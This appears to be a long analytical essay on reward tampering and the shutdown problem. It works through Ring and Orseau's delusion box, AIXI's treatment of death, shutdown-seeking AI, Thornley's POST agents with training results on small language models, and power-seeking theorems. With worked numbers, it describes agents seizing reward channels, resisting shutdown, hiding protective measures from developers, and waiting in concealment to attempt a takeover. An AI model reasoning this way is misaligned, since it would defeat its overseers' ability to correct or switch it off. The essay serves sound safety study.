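The agent keeps acting because it doubts that its reward will continue, so perhaps it could remove the doubt without removing the danger. An agent willing to tamper with its reward might also edit its own forecasts to make itself certain that the reward will never stop. Changing a few numbers in its memory would surely be easier than securing a camera against everyone on Earth. After the edit, the agent would rate all actions equally, so doing nothing would be optimal by its own estimate.

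The problem with this suggestion is that the agent has to decide whether to make the edit using the expectations it has beforehand. In the earlier example with the suspicious engineer, an agent that will stay careful expects a value of 90.99. If it thinks the edit would make it careless, it expects only 50.25 from making the edit. The edited agent would calculate its value as 100, but the present agent is trying to receive rewards, not to produce a high calculation, and it expects the edited agent to receive fewer rewards.

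The same reasoning explains why the agent would put a paper marked "1" in front of the camera but would not alter its forecast to predict endless reward. Only the paper would change the rewards that arrive. *The Lebowski Theorem* quotes a similar argument about goals from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would judge its effects by the wishes he has before taking it.

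Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a self-modifying design, has this principle built in, because it rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite would be beneficial. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call an agent "realistic" if it judges the future by its current utility function and recognizes that its modified self will choose its later actions. They prove that every optimal policy for such an agent makes only harmless changes.

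Everitt, Filan and colleagues model an agent that can edit its policy or its utility function. They assume that its beliefs stay intact, so their proof does not directly cover edited beliefs. The proof seems to carry over when a belief edit affects outcomes only through the agent's later actions, because such an edit amounts to a change of policy. They add that a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program to get high rewards without winning. An agent that refuses to edit itself can therefore still seize an external reward channel.

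Other agents, which Everitt, Filan and colleagues call "ignorant", plan as though their present policy will remain in charge whatever they do to themselves. In the engineer example, an ignorant agent would expect 90.99 with or without the edit. It may therefore make itself certain, or damage its own circuitry, because nothing in its calculation counts against doing so. Agents whose designers assumed that actions can affect only the outside world are typically ignorant in this sense.

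A "hedonistic" agent evaluates each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that switching to a function that always returns 1 is optimal for such an agent. The theorem is about goals, but a similar flaw could affect beliefs. If an agent scored each edit to itself by the value it would calculate after the edit, it would prefer a mistaken estimate of 100 to an accurate one of 90.99. It would then have no reason to guard its reward channel, which would survive only by luck or because the agent broke ties in favor of caution.

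An agent may have no reason to edit its beliefs even when its reward depends on them, as with a cleaning robot rewarded for believing that the floor is clean. Everitt and colleagues analyze such agents in their work on reward tampering, assuming that the reward function is fixed and that the agent plans with its current predictive model, the part that forms its beliefs. If the agent takes into account that a changed model would alter its later choices, it may want to preserve the model it has. If it ignores this effect, it has no reason to influence the model, even to protect it from accidents.

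Both of these results require the predictive model to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people can read the model, editing it may be worthwhile even as judged by the agent's current forecasts. Suppose the engineer can inspect those forecasts and is more likely to leave the paper alone if the agent is certain of its reward, because such an agent seems to have no reason to fight. If making itself certain would lower the hazard from 0.01 to 0.001, the edit would raise the agent's value from 50.25 to 90.99, and the agent would make it to protect its reward.

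## What the agent expects after a cut

An agent has a reason to protect its pinned reward only if it expects a cut to leave it worse off. Most of the calculations so far assume it would receive no reward after a cut. Some other possible outcomes would make the agent indifferent to a cut or even eager for one.

### The delusion box and the survival agent

Ring and Orseau (2011) give an early formal version of the argument for protection in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent change its own inputs before they arrive. At each step the agent chooses an action and writes a program for the box, which turns everything the world sends into what the agent receives. Ring and Orseau argue that a reward maximizer will use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step, much as the agent in the camera example holds up a paper marked "1".

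This agent can change its reward and leave the rest of its input alone, so it still sees the world around it. But an agent rewarded for predicting its inputs has to replace them with something predictable, because the information it needs to survive also causes prediction errors, and then it can't see threats coming.

Ring and Orseau then make the agent mortal by storing its code in the world, where other things can rewrite it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. At each step, both agents look the same fixed number of steps ahead.

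Their main result, Statement 6, is that an optimal reward maximizer with a delusion box acts exactly like an optimal survival agent. They argue for it in a special case where the agent's code can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0. Through its other observations, the agent still receives everything the world sends, including the true reward, so using the box hides nothing from it. Both agents also know from the start how their world works.

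While the original code is running, the agent sets the box to 1 and receives a reward of 1. If the simpleton has replaced that code, the reward is 0. The survival agent also scores 1 when the code is intact and 0 otherwise. Since the two agents score every possible future the same way, the same policies are optimal for both.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" because most of them are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. They suggest, without proof, that Statement 6 applies more generally, and that real-world reward maximizers with a delusion box could behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They also think it reasonable to assume, again without proof, that an agent that has to learn about its world would behave similarly, and identically in the limit.

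A reward maximizer protects whatever keeps the reward coming. In Ring and Orseau's special case, that is its own code, because the only other program, the simpleton, would set the reward to 0. If the simpleton also kept the box at 1, the original agent would expect the same rewards after the replacement as before it, and would have no reason to defend its code.

Ring and Orseau contrast this agent with a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its world as it can. It learns most from observations it did not expect and nothing useful from inputs it wrote itself, so they argue that it will not keep using the box. It still has to protect its code, since a simpleton would not choose informative actions, and they expect the threat of death to make it somewhat timid. But unlike the reward maximizer with the box, which only has to stay alive, it also has to keep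 finding things out, so they argue that it is not equivalent to a survival agent.

### Losing the paper and losing power

After a cut in the camera example, the agent could lose the paper, so that its reward goes back to the number on the box, or it could lose power. How bad the cut is for the agent depends on which of these happens.

If the box will always display 0.6, the agent expects a value C of 60 after losing the paper, because a reward of 0.6 at every step is worth 60 at γ = 0.99. With a hazard of 0.001, the difference between V and C is 36.4, compared with 90.99 when C is 0. One careless step near the suspicious engineer lowers the agent's expected discounted reward by about 0.32, compared with 0.81 when C is 0. The agent has less to lose, but it still has a reason to be careful. If the box would always display 1, losing the paper would not reduce the agent's reward, and the agent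 could ignore the engineer.

Suppose the designers subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards run from −1 to 0. If the agent keeps running whatever happens, V and C each fall by 100. The difference between them stays the same, so the agent's choices do too. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves its choices unchanged.

Shutdown is different because there are no rewards after it to subtract anything from. A sum with no more terms adds up to 0, whatever scale the designers use for the rewards before it. The following values assume that the stated outcome is certain and lasts forever, with γ = 0.99:

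| Range of rewards | Pinned reward | Value with the paper in place | Value without the paper | Value of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −40 | 0 |
| −2 to −1 | −1 | −100 | −140 | 0 |

In all three rows the agent gets the highest reward its channel can deliver and would lose 40 if someone took the paper away. But it resists shutdown in the top row, is indifferent to it in the middle row and seeks it in the bottom row.

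Even a small risk of losing the paper ends the indifference in the middle row. If the probability that someone removes the paper is 0.001 per step, carrying on is worth about −3.6, since the agent may end up with −0.4 at every step. Shutdown is still worth 0, because the agent cannot lose its paper once it has stopped running, so an agent that can switch itself off would do so.

Designers can avoid this dependence on the scale by treating shutdown as another situation with its own reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward, including that one, then doesn't change the agent's choices, because they depend on how shutdown compares with the rewards for carrying on. A designer who never considers how to value shutdown has in effect set its value at 0.

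### Death in AIXI

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same dependence in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of a perfectly general learner. AIXI, which no real computer could run, considers every computable hypothesis about its world, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, meaning that it will observe nothing more and take no more actions. If the probabilities add up to 0.99, the agent gives itself a 1 per cent chance of dying at that step. They prove that every policy then has the same value as it would if death were a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent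 therefore behaves as though death has a reward of 0, even though its design doesn't specify one.

They then consider an agent that maximizes reward in the same way but knows how its world works. If rewards are never negative, this agent will not take an action that is certain to kill it at once, as long as some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, it will take such an action whenever it has one. These theorems cover only certain and immediate death, but the formula for V extends the result to smaller risks when the reward is pinned. With a reward of −1 at every step, a shutdown hazard of 0.001 gives a value of −90.99 and a hazard of 0.01 gives −50.25, so the agent prefers the higher hazard.

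Martin and colleagues also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, for the actions it actually takes, tends to zero with probability 1 in both safe and dangerous worlds. This happens because each step it survives is evidence that it is safe, even if its world is dangerous. Suppose an agent starts with even odds between a world with no risk of death and one with a 1 per cent risk at every step. If it survives 500 steps, its probability for the dangerous world falls to about 0.7 per cent. An agent in the dangerous world would have been very lucky to survive that long, and its risk at the next step would still be 1 per cent.

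An agent can learn more easily from a cut that leaves it running. If it has lost its paper and put it back, it knows that people sometimes remove it. But no running agent has experienced its own permanent shutdown, so an agent that relies on its own record may come to underestimate that risk. It would then be less willing to give up other things for protection, although its estimate would not reach zero after any finite number of steps.

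The agent may also keep expecting harm from actions it has always avoided. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping might be harmless. Similarly, if Ring and Orseau's survival agent comes to believe that an action would delete its code, it may never try that action again and so never find out if the danger has passed.

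Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. They accept that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and would need a relatively safe way to self-destruct.

A seized reward channel could defeat this plan. Suppose the developers send the agent −1 at every step, but the camera reads any number it is shown. An agent that realizes this can hold up a paper marked "1". Running is then worth 100 and shutdown is still worth 0, so an agent that had preferred shutdown now has a strong reason to keep running. The tripwire works on a reward maximizer only if the channel cannot deliver a positive number, whoever supplies it.

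### Agents that seek shutdown

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. To get useful work out of it, the developers put obstacles between the AI and shutdown, then remove them once it completes its tasks. They might lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer the AI access in return for work. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and turn itself off, so the goal would also work as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

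Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of shutting down avoids most of the endless precautions that other goals lead to. An AI that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them and making spares. Once an AI has shut down, it can't do anything more. Conitzer saw the same advantage in a shutdown button that works.

An AI that wanted to shut down only temporarily might still set up defenses first, to stop people from disabling it while it was off. One that wanted permanent shutdown might consider disempowering humanity first, in case a failed attempt left it without another chance. Goldstein and Robinson reply that fighting humanity would put the AI's goal at risk, and that a reasonable attempt to shut down would be more reliable. They also accept that the AI may resist efforts to remove its shutdown goal, because without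 that goal it would be less likely to shut down. It would then be protecting its route to shutdown for much the same reason that other agents protect a reward channel.

The training method also matters. Goldstein and Robinson suggest giving the AI a large reward whenever it presses a shutdown button. They warn that the AI may come to care about pressing the button, disconnect the button from the power supply and press it without shutting down. This would be the optimal policy for an exact reward maximizer, if it were possible, because the AI could keep pressing the button and collect many large rewards instead of one. As a possible solution, Goldstein and Robinson mention the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied.

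The main objection to shutdown-seeking AI comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who worried that such an AI would manipulate people into turning it off. Suppose the AI receives −1 at every step until shutdown, with γ = 0.99. If it never shuts down, its value is −100. If the developers promise to shut it down after a task that takes 100 steps, doing the task is worth −63.4, so the AI has a reason to work. But if it could frighten them into shutting it down after ten steps, an optimal policy would do so, because its value would then be −9.6.

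Goldstein and Robinson treat this as a problem of designing the AI's surroundings. If an AI that should be making cute pictures of animals makes disturbing ones to get itself turned off, the developers can turn it off, change the setup and try again. They could also respond to bad behavior with a slow shutdown, cutting the AI's computing power to a level too low for further manipulation but not quite low enough to count as off. If a shutdown obtained by threats took 200 steps, it would be worth −86.6 to the AI, and doing the task would be the better choice.

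This reply works only if the developers can stick to the arrangement. They would have to leave a threatening AI partly running when they might most want to shut it down completely, and a capable AI could work out whether they would really leave it running. The first provocation might also do serious harm before anyone could try again. Goldstein and Robinson accept that there may be no arrangement that would restrain a superintelligence, but they think this would be difficult to show.

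### Agents with no preference about when they stop

An agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it would seem safer. A reward pinned at 0 produces such an agent if nobody can take the paper away, but a small change in the reward can end this indifference. If the reward were pinned at 0.01 instead, carrying on would be worth 1 and the agent would resist shutdown.

Thornley (2024) proves in *The shutdown problem* that this difficulty is general. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and an agent that prefers to stop will try to get them to press it. A useful agent will nearly always have one of these preferences.

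Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. For any given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are transitive and complete, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. (Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal, so that even the slightest improvement to one would make the agent prefer it.) In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to influence the button. Thornley also proves that more patient agents will sacrifice more now to control the button later.

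Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this picture leaves out requests. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that cared about human wishes might prefer to keep running unless someone asked it to stop. The request would be evidence that continuing could do great harm, and the AI might also dislike defying people. This is a good reply to the claim that AIs in general will be hard to turn off, but it doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about a reward pinned at its maximum, because a shutdown request warns that agent of a cut without giving it a reason to value its reward less.

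Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes to avoid the difficulty by training agents to have incomplete preferences, specifically Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, so a POST-agent has preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. By "no preference" Thornley means that the agent chooses at random, and continues to do so however much better or worse one of the lives becomes. Thornley compares this to someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

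Most actions don't fix the length of the agent's life but only change the odds. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads to a rule called Neutrality+ for such cases. The agent works out how well an action would turn out for each possible length of life, and adds up the results without weighting them by how likely each length is. In symbols, if actions X and Y leave the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

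Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the agent's life lasts l steps, and the sums run over all the possible lengths. Thornley says that such an agent acts roughly as you might if you were certain that you couldn't affect your chance of dying at each moment.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and will run for either 10 steps or 100. At γ = 0.99, the discounted returns from these runs are 9.6 and 63.4. If the agent leaves its off switch alone, the chance of the short run is 90 per cent. Disabling the switch reduces this chance to 10 per cent, but the agent forfeits one reward now. An ordinary reward maximizer disables the switch because this raises its expected return from about 15 to about 57. An agent that follows Neutrality+ leaves the switch alone because it compares 9.6 + 63.4 = 73 for doing so with 8.6 + 62.4 = 71 for disabling it.

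The agent leaves the switch alone in this example only because disabling it would mean losing one reward. If the agent could disable the switch without losing any reward, both options would score 73, and Neutrality+ would not determine which one it chose. Thornley's argument that these agents allow shutdown relies on their being unwilling to give up reward to change how long they live. When an agent's reward stays at 1 whatever it does, it can resist shutdown in many ways without losing reward, so a Neutrality+ agent might or might not resist.

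### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley and others have developed a training method called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The agent attempts the same task many times without remembering its earlier attempts, and it earns less for a length of life that it has already chosen often. The trainers multiply the reward in attempt i by λ raised to the power a − (i − 1)/k, where a is the number of earlier attempts in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths available, an agent that chose the long life in its first two attempts has its third reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again and by about 1.11 if it switches. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't alternate between lengths, and the best it can do is choose at random.

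In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley and colleagues (2025) first tried this on simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to neural networks. Each grid contains a button that delays shutdown, and a neutral agent should press it about half the time. On 200 grids not seen in training, the neural networks' choices between early and delayed shutdown were on average about as random as a 79–21 split. Compared with agents trained in the usual way, they also collected 11 or 18 per cent more of the coins available in the time they had chosen, depending on the training algorithm. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this and think the randomness may prevent overfitting.

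A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted on the forum LessWrong, reports a test closer to the off-switch problem. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between short and long runs. They then gave the models 500 new prompts, each offering a trade that would make a longer run more likely. The trade raised the expected score but lowered the score for each possible length, so an agent that followed Neutrality+ exactly would never accept it. Before training, Qwen's average probability of accepting was 0.62 and Llama's was 0.42. Training lowered these to 0.30 and 0.23. Accepting was each model's most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training, and on less than 1 per cent afterwards.

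The models had moved a long way toward Neutrality+, although neither had reached it. In a further test, the models could influence the time of shutdown without giving anything up, as an agent with a pinned reward often could. The trained Qwen model was nearly indifferent to doing so, as Neutrality+ implies. Llama was still reluctant to interfere, which is safer but isn't what Neutrality+ requires.

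Thorstad objects that POST-agents give up too much. In one example, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, whereas a POST-agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, however many coins the long one offers. Thornley argues that agents that follow Neutrality+ can still be useful, and the LessWrong post lists an experimental test of this as future work. This loss matters only while the agent is doing something worthwhile, though. Once the agent has fixed its reward at the maximum, a longer run would bring it more reward without benefiting its developers.

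### Defending the paper without resisting shutdown

Even a perfect POST-agent could defend its reward channel, because taking the paper away does not shorten the agent's life. Over a life of 100 steps, the total discounted reward is 63.4 if the paper stays up throughout, and about 41.9 if someone removes it after ten steps and the box displays 0.6 from then on. Both lives are equally long, so POST allows the agent to prefer the one with more reward, and an agent that cares about reward will do so. It would then have the usual reasons to tape the paper down or stop the engineer. Thornley's proposal doesn't cover this case, because it is meant only to produce agents that allow shutdown, not agents that also let people modify them.

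Neutrality+ might even make such an agent bolder. Suppose it could save the paper by attacking the engineer, but the developers would then be much more likely to switch it off early. An ordinary reward maximizer would count the lost rewards against the attack. An agent that follows Neutrality+ ignores how likely each length of life is, as long as the same lengths remain possible, so the threat of shutdown would not deter it.

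The developers could still try to turn this agent off, and it would not spend resources to stop them. But protecting the paper may interfere with the switch as a side effect. If the agent builds a locked enclosure around the camera and the switch is inside, nobody can reach either of them. Neutrality+ permits this whenever the benefit of a safer paper outweighs the resources used on the enclosure, summed over the agent's possible lifespans. The LessWrong post reports a test with the same structure, in which influencing when shutdown happened also raised the score for each possible lifespan. The trained Qwen model favored influencing the shutdown time.

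The agent could also build another AI to guard the paper. A reply in the LessWrong comments concedes that POST alone does not guarantee against this, since a POST-agent would create other agents if that looked worthwhile for every possible length of life. The reply adds that the agent would not spend resources hiding such a project to avoid an early shutdown, so people would probably notice it and could intervene.

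## How much protection is worth having

An agent whose reward is already at its maximum will tape down its paper if the tape lowers the risk of losing that reward and doesn't reduce the reward itself. It doesn't follow that the agent would build a fortress around the camera and take all the energy on Earth to run it. Whether the agent ever has enough protection depends on how much each further precaution lowers the risk and how much reward the agent gives up for it.

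### The energy argument

In their article for The Conversation, Cohen and colleagues argue that the agent can always use more energy to make the camera a little safer from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling people. People need some of that energy to grow food, so they would be competing with the agent for it. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, quotes the original paper's warning that such an agent could keep control of its reward by eliminating potential threats and spending "all available energy" on protecting its computer. The competition arises only because energy is limited. Futurism's *We're Doomed* quotes Cohen as saying that the outcome in a world with infinite resources would be extremely uncertain.

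The paper rests on six assumptions. Four concern whether the agent discovers that it can seize its reward channel, and the other two concern what it can do afterwards. Cohen sets out the last two in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. One is that if nobody can find a theoretical reason that something is impossible, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably do it. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any winnable contest. Here the contest is for control of energy and infrastructure.

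Cohen gives rough odds that these assumptions fail, leaning toward optimism about human survival. The odds apply to very advanced agents whose developers make no effort to avoid the problem. Cohen gives a 15 per cent chance that the assumption about what is possible fails for at least a tenth of such agents, and a 5 per cent chance that the assumption about winning fails for at least one in a hundred.

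Besides these two assumptions about ability, the energy argument needs two premises about what the agent would gain. Extra energy must always lower the hazard, and using it must never lower the reward. Cohen defends the second premise in the Hear This Idea interview, saying that people feel it is bad to use up energy, but it is unclear how anyone would build this feeling into an agent that only maximizes reward. A paper marked "1" shows the same number however much energy the agent uses. The agent might still save energy for later threats, but this would not help people who needed it for food.

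Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering maintenance. They compare the AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish, grows into a grizzly and realizes it can take the fish from its trainer's hands. To be sure of getting the electricity and spare parts it needs, the AI might seek control over much of human society and its economic infrastructure. But people run the power stations and chip factories, and killing them would put the AI's reward at greater risk unless it could already do their jobs. For a time, controlling people may therefore be safer for the AI than killing them.

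### The value of one more precaution

Suppose each unit of protection halves the hazard, starting from 0.01 per step. The table gives the value of the reward stream at γ = 0.99, first if protection is free and then if each unit costs 0.01 of reward at every step:

| Units of protection | Hazard per step | Value if protection is free | Value if each unit costs 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 50.25 | 50.25 |
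| 1 | 0.005 | 66.89 | 66.22 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 80.16 | 78.56 |
| 4 | 0.00063 | 94.17 | 90.41 |
| 5 | 0.00031 | 97.00 | 92.15 |
| 6 | 0.00016 | 98.48 | 92.57 |
| 7 | 0.00008 | 99.23 | 92.29 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 99.90 | 89.91 |

Halving the hazard from 0.01 gains 16.6, halving it from 0.001 gains 4.3, and halving it from one in a million gains about 0.005. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an exactly optimal agent would never stop adding protection if doing so sacrificed no reward.

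If protection reduces reward, the agent eventually stops adding it. Each further unit takes 0.01 from every step of a stream worth nearly 100 steps, or about one reward in total. The added safety is worth more than that for the sixth unit but less for the seventh, so the agent stops at six. It then has a value of about 92.6 and accepts a hazard of about one in 6,400 per step. Reducing the loss per unit a hundredfold raises the best number of units only to 13.

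The stopping point also depends on how patient the agent is. At the original price, the agent does best with three units for γ = 0.9, six for γ = 0.99 and nine for γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.5, it buys no protection, because halving a hazard of 0.01 is worth less to it than the price.

Cohen says in the interview that a reward maximizer would take actions that raised its chance of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this improvement is worth at most 0.00009 of a single maximal reward. An agent would give up one such reward for it only if γ were above about 0.9999991. A less patient agent would take those actions only if they required giving up almost no reward.

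An agent's patience also depends on the length of a step. If a step is an hour and γ is 0.99, a reward a month away has less than a thousandth of the weight of the next one. Such an agent would have far more reason to guard against the engineer who is due on Monday than against a comet that might arrive in a hundred years. It would still prefer to have a comet defense if that took no energy, but it would use its limited energy on nearer threats first. For a reward a century away to count half as much as the next one, γ would have to be about 0.9999992.

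Designers might try to get the agent to stop adding protection at some point by subtracting a penalty for energy use from its reward. This would not work if they subtracted it from the number on the box, because the agent has covered the box with its paper, which removes the penalty along with the task. They would have to subtract it somewhere the agent cannot reach, such as after the camera has read the number.

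### Theorems about taking resources

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use a simplified world to prove a result close to the energy argument. They divide this world into regions, and the agent can act in each one. Some actions use up resources, others produce them, and the agent tries to reach the final state it values most. A "cheap lunch" is a plan within one region that returns all the resources it uses and produces some extra, as a solar panel does when it generates more energy than was used to make it.

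Suppose the agent does not care what happens to a wheat field. If a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the field, though leaving them may be equally good. But if the extra resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy takes resources from the field. This remains true if the agent cares about the field a little, provided that the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the field.

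Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which every region is a row of ones and zeros. The agent can burn a bit, destroying it, to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a zero into a one. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose a region it ignores has eight bits, and there are eight zeros elsewhere. Every optimal strategy burns at least seven of the eight bits. But if there are only three zeros elsewhere, the agent needs only three units of energy, and the other five bits can survive.

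The energy argument assumes that protection is never finished in this way. The theorems show that an agent will take resources that are useful to it, but whether more energy would make the paper safer depends on cameras, comets and people. Extra resources also can never harm the agent in the model, whereas a real stockpile might harm it, for example by attracting the attention of whoever controls the off switch.

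Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent may leave a region alone if taking its resources would use up more than the agent would gain. They doubt this would protect people from a very powerful agent, since each square meter of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. They expect an agent to trade and cooperate with people only as long as it gains more that way than by force.

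In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds the power-seeking theorems unsurprising. An AI that didn't care about people would not treat them well, just as Thorstad, who doesn't care about the welfare of coffee beans, grinds them up every morning. Thorstad argues that showing AI in general to be dangerous would require considering agents that do care about people, for instance because their designers gave a high weight to the region where people live.

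That objection is fair against the theorems as an argument about AI in general, but weaker against a result about an agent that cares only about its reward. Thorstad's point about degree applies to both. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and fewer still would try to take over the world. Similarly, a proof that an agent will seek some power does not show that it will seek enough to disempower humanity. An agent may strictly prefer one more free unit of protection, but we can't infer from that how many units are available or whether any of them requires a takeover.

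Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who reshuffle the rewards attached to possible states of the world and ask what would be optimal under the resulting reward functions. For most reshufflings, the agent does better to go where more options remain open, and so to avoid shutdown, which leaves none. Turner and colleagues conjecture from this that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that the conjecture goes well beyond what they prove.

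Thorstad also argues that counting options can be misleading. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reshufflings favor entering it. A sophisticated agent might see that Dreamland is much the same as shutdown, but then the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior. If instead the agent would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

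When the agent's reward is pinned, its reward function is already known, so we don't need to count reward functions. Such an agent might even reduce its own options, for example by sealing itself and its camera in a vault. Thorstad cites work by Dmitri Gallow suggesting that only a few general tendencies follow if we assume little about an AI's designers. One is to leave less of the future up to chance, which describes lowering the hazard fairly well.

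### Protection that makes things worse

A precaution can reduce one risk and increase another. Suppose the hazard is 0.001 per step, mostly from thieves stealing the camera. Armed guards would cut this to 0.0002, but the developers would notice them and might then switch the agent off, which adds a hazard of 0.002. The total hazard would rise to 0.0022, and the value of the stream would fall from 90.99 to about 82.1. If the agent could hide the guards, the value would instead rise to about 98.1. The threat of being switched off therefore deters the agent from protecting itself openly but gives it a reason to do so in secret.

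Some precautions involve a single risky step, such as moving the camera to a safer building. Suppose the move would permanently halve the hazard but might break the camera beyond repair. The agent would accept up to about a 25 per cent chance of breaking it if the hazard were 0.01, about 4.5 per cent if it were 0.001, and only about one chance in 20,000 if it were one in a million. An agent therefore accepts less risk in a single step as its channel becomes safer.

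Cohen makes the same point in the interview when the hosts ask why the agent would not rewrite its own code, which seems easier than taking over the world. He answers that once the agent is almost certain of maximal reward forever, it has good reason to avoid doing things nobody has done before. Taking its computer apart would be one of those things, and a mistake could leave the agent unable to act effectively.

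A takeover is also risky. Suppose success would reduce the hazard to zero and failure would end the reward at once. Success is worth 100 at γ = 0.99, so the attempt is worthwhile if its probability of success is greater than the agent's present value divided by 100. An agent with a hazard of 0.01 would need a slightly better than even chance of success. The required chance rises to about 91 per cent with a hazard of 0.001 and about 99 per cent with a hazard of 0.0001.

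An agent is most willing to gamble on a takeover when it expects to lose its reward soon. If people could convince it that they would leave its reward channel alone, it would need better odds before it attacked them. Keeping an agreement with them might then be the best way to protect its reward. But this would not protect people from an agent that was certain to win, because it would prefer a takeover to an agreement that left any risk to its reward.

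Other AI systems might oppose the takeover, but Cohen doubts they would. Two equally capable agents could share most of their defenses, since a system for deflecting comets would protect both agents' rewards. A weaker agent assigned to watch a stronger one might keep quiet if offered maximal reward. Developers could instead reward one agent for thwarting the other, but Cohen expects the standoff to last only until one agent gains an advantage.

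The agent may also be unable to do much to protect its reward. A program that can only print text cannot build a vault, though it might persuade someone else to build one. Cohen does not claim in the essay that AI of merely human ability could take over the world, and considers such AI dangerous only if it helps to create something more advanced. In the interview, Cohen adds that an agent too weak to take over would probably be shut down if it did anything that looked bad, so misbehaving would be a poor way to maximize its reward. Such an agent could seem content with very little protection because it could not safely get more.

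### Keeping still as a strategy

An agent that may become more powerful later might best protect its reward channel now by doing nothing suspicious. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI planning to tamper with its reward would have to wait until it had a workable plan for taking over. Until then it would hide its intentions and gather power. It might care about the rewards it earned in the meantime only as a way of avoiding suspicion, because it could collect so much more after a takeover.

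An agent may do best to delay a takeover if its chance of success will improve enough. Suppose it has already seized its channel without anyone noticing, and the hazard is 0.001 per step as long as it stays hidden. Attempting a takeover now, with a 60 per cent chance of success, is worth 60, while staying hidden forever is worth 90.99. If the chance of success will be 99 per cent after 100 steps, waiting until then to attack is better than either, at about 93.6. If the chance will never exceed 90 per cent, the agent does better to stay hidden.

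For the first 100 steps, an agent that plans to attack and one that never will may behave identically. Either could also look like an agent that is idle because all its actions have equal value. But changing the indifferent agent's tie-breaking rule could make it move constantly without losing value. The same change would not affect an agent that keeps still to avoid attention, because moving would raise its hazard.

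The two kinds of idle agent also respond differently to new opportunities to protect their reward. If the engineer goes home and leaves a roll of tape on the desk, an agent that was keeping still out of caution would tape down its paper, while an agent that is certain its reward can never stop would have no reason to. In principle, developers could tell them apart by leaving tape out and seeing whether the agent uses it.

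However, a capable agent might suspect a trap and leave the tape alone until it was sure nobody was watching. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that testing is unlikely to reveal dangerous tendencies in sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods. They propose barring developers from building such agents.

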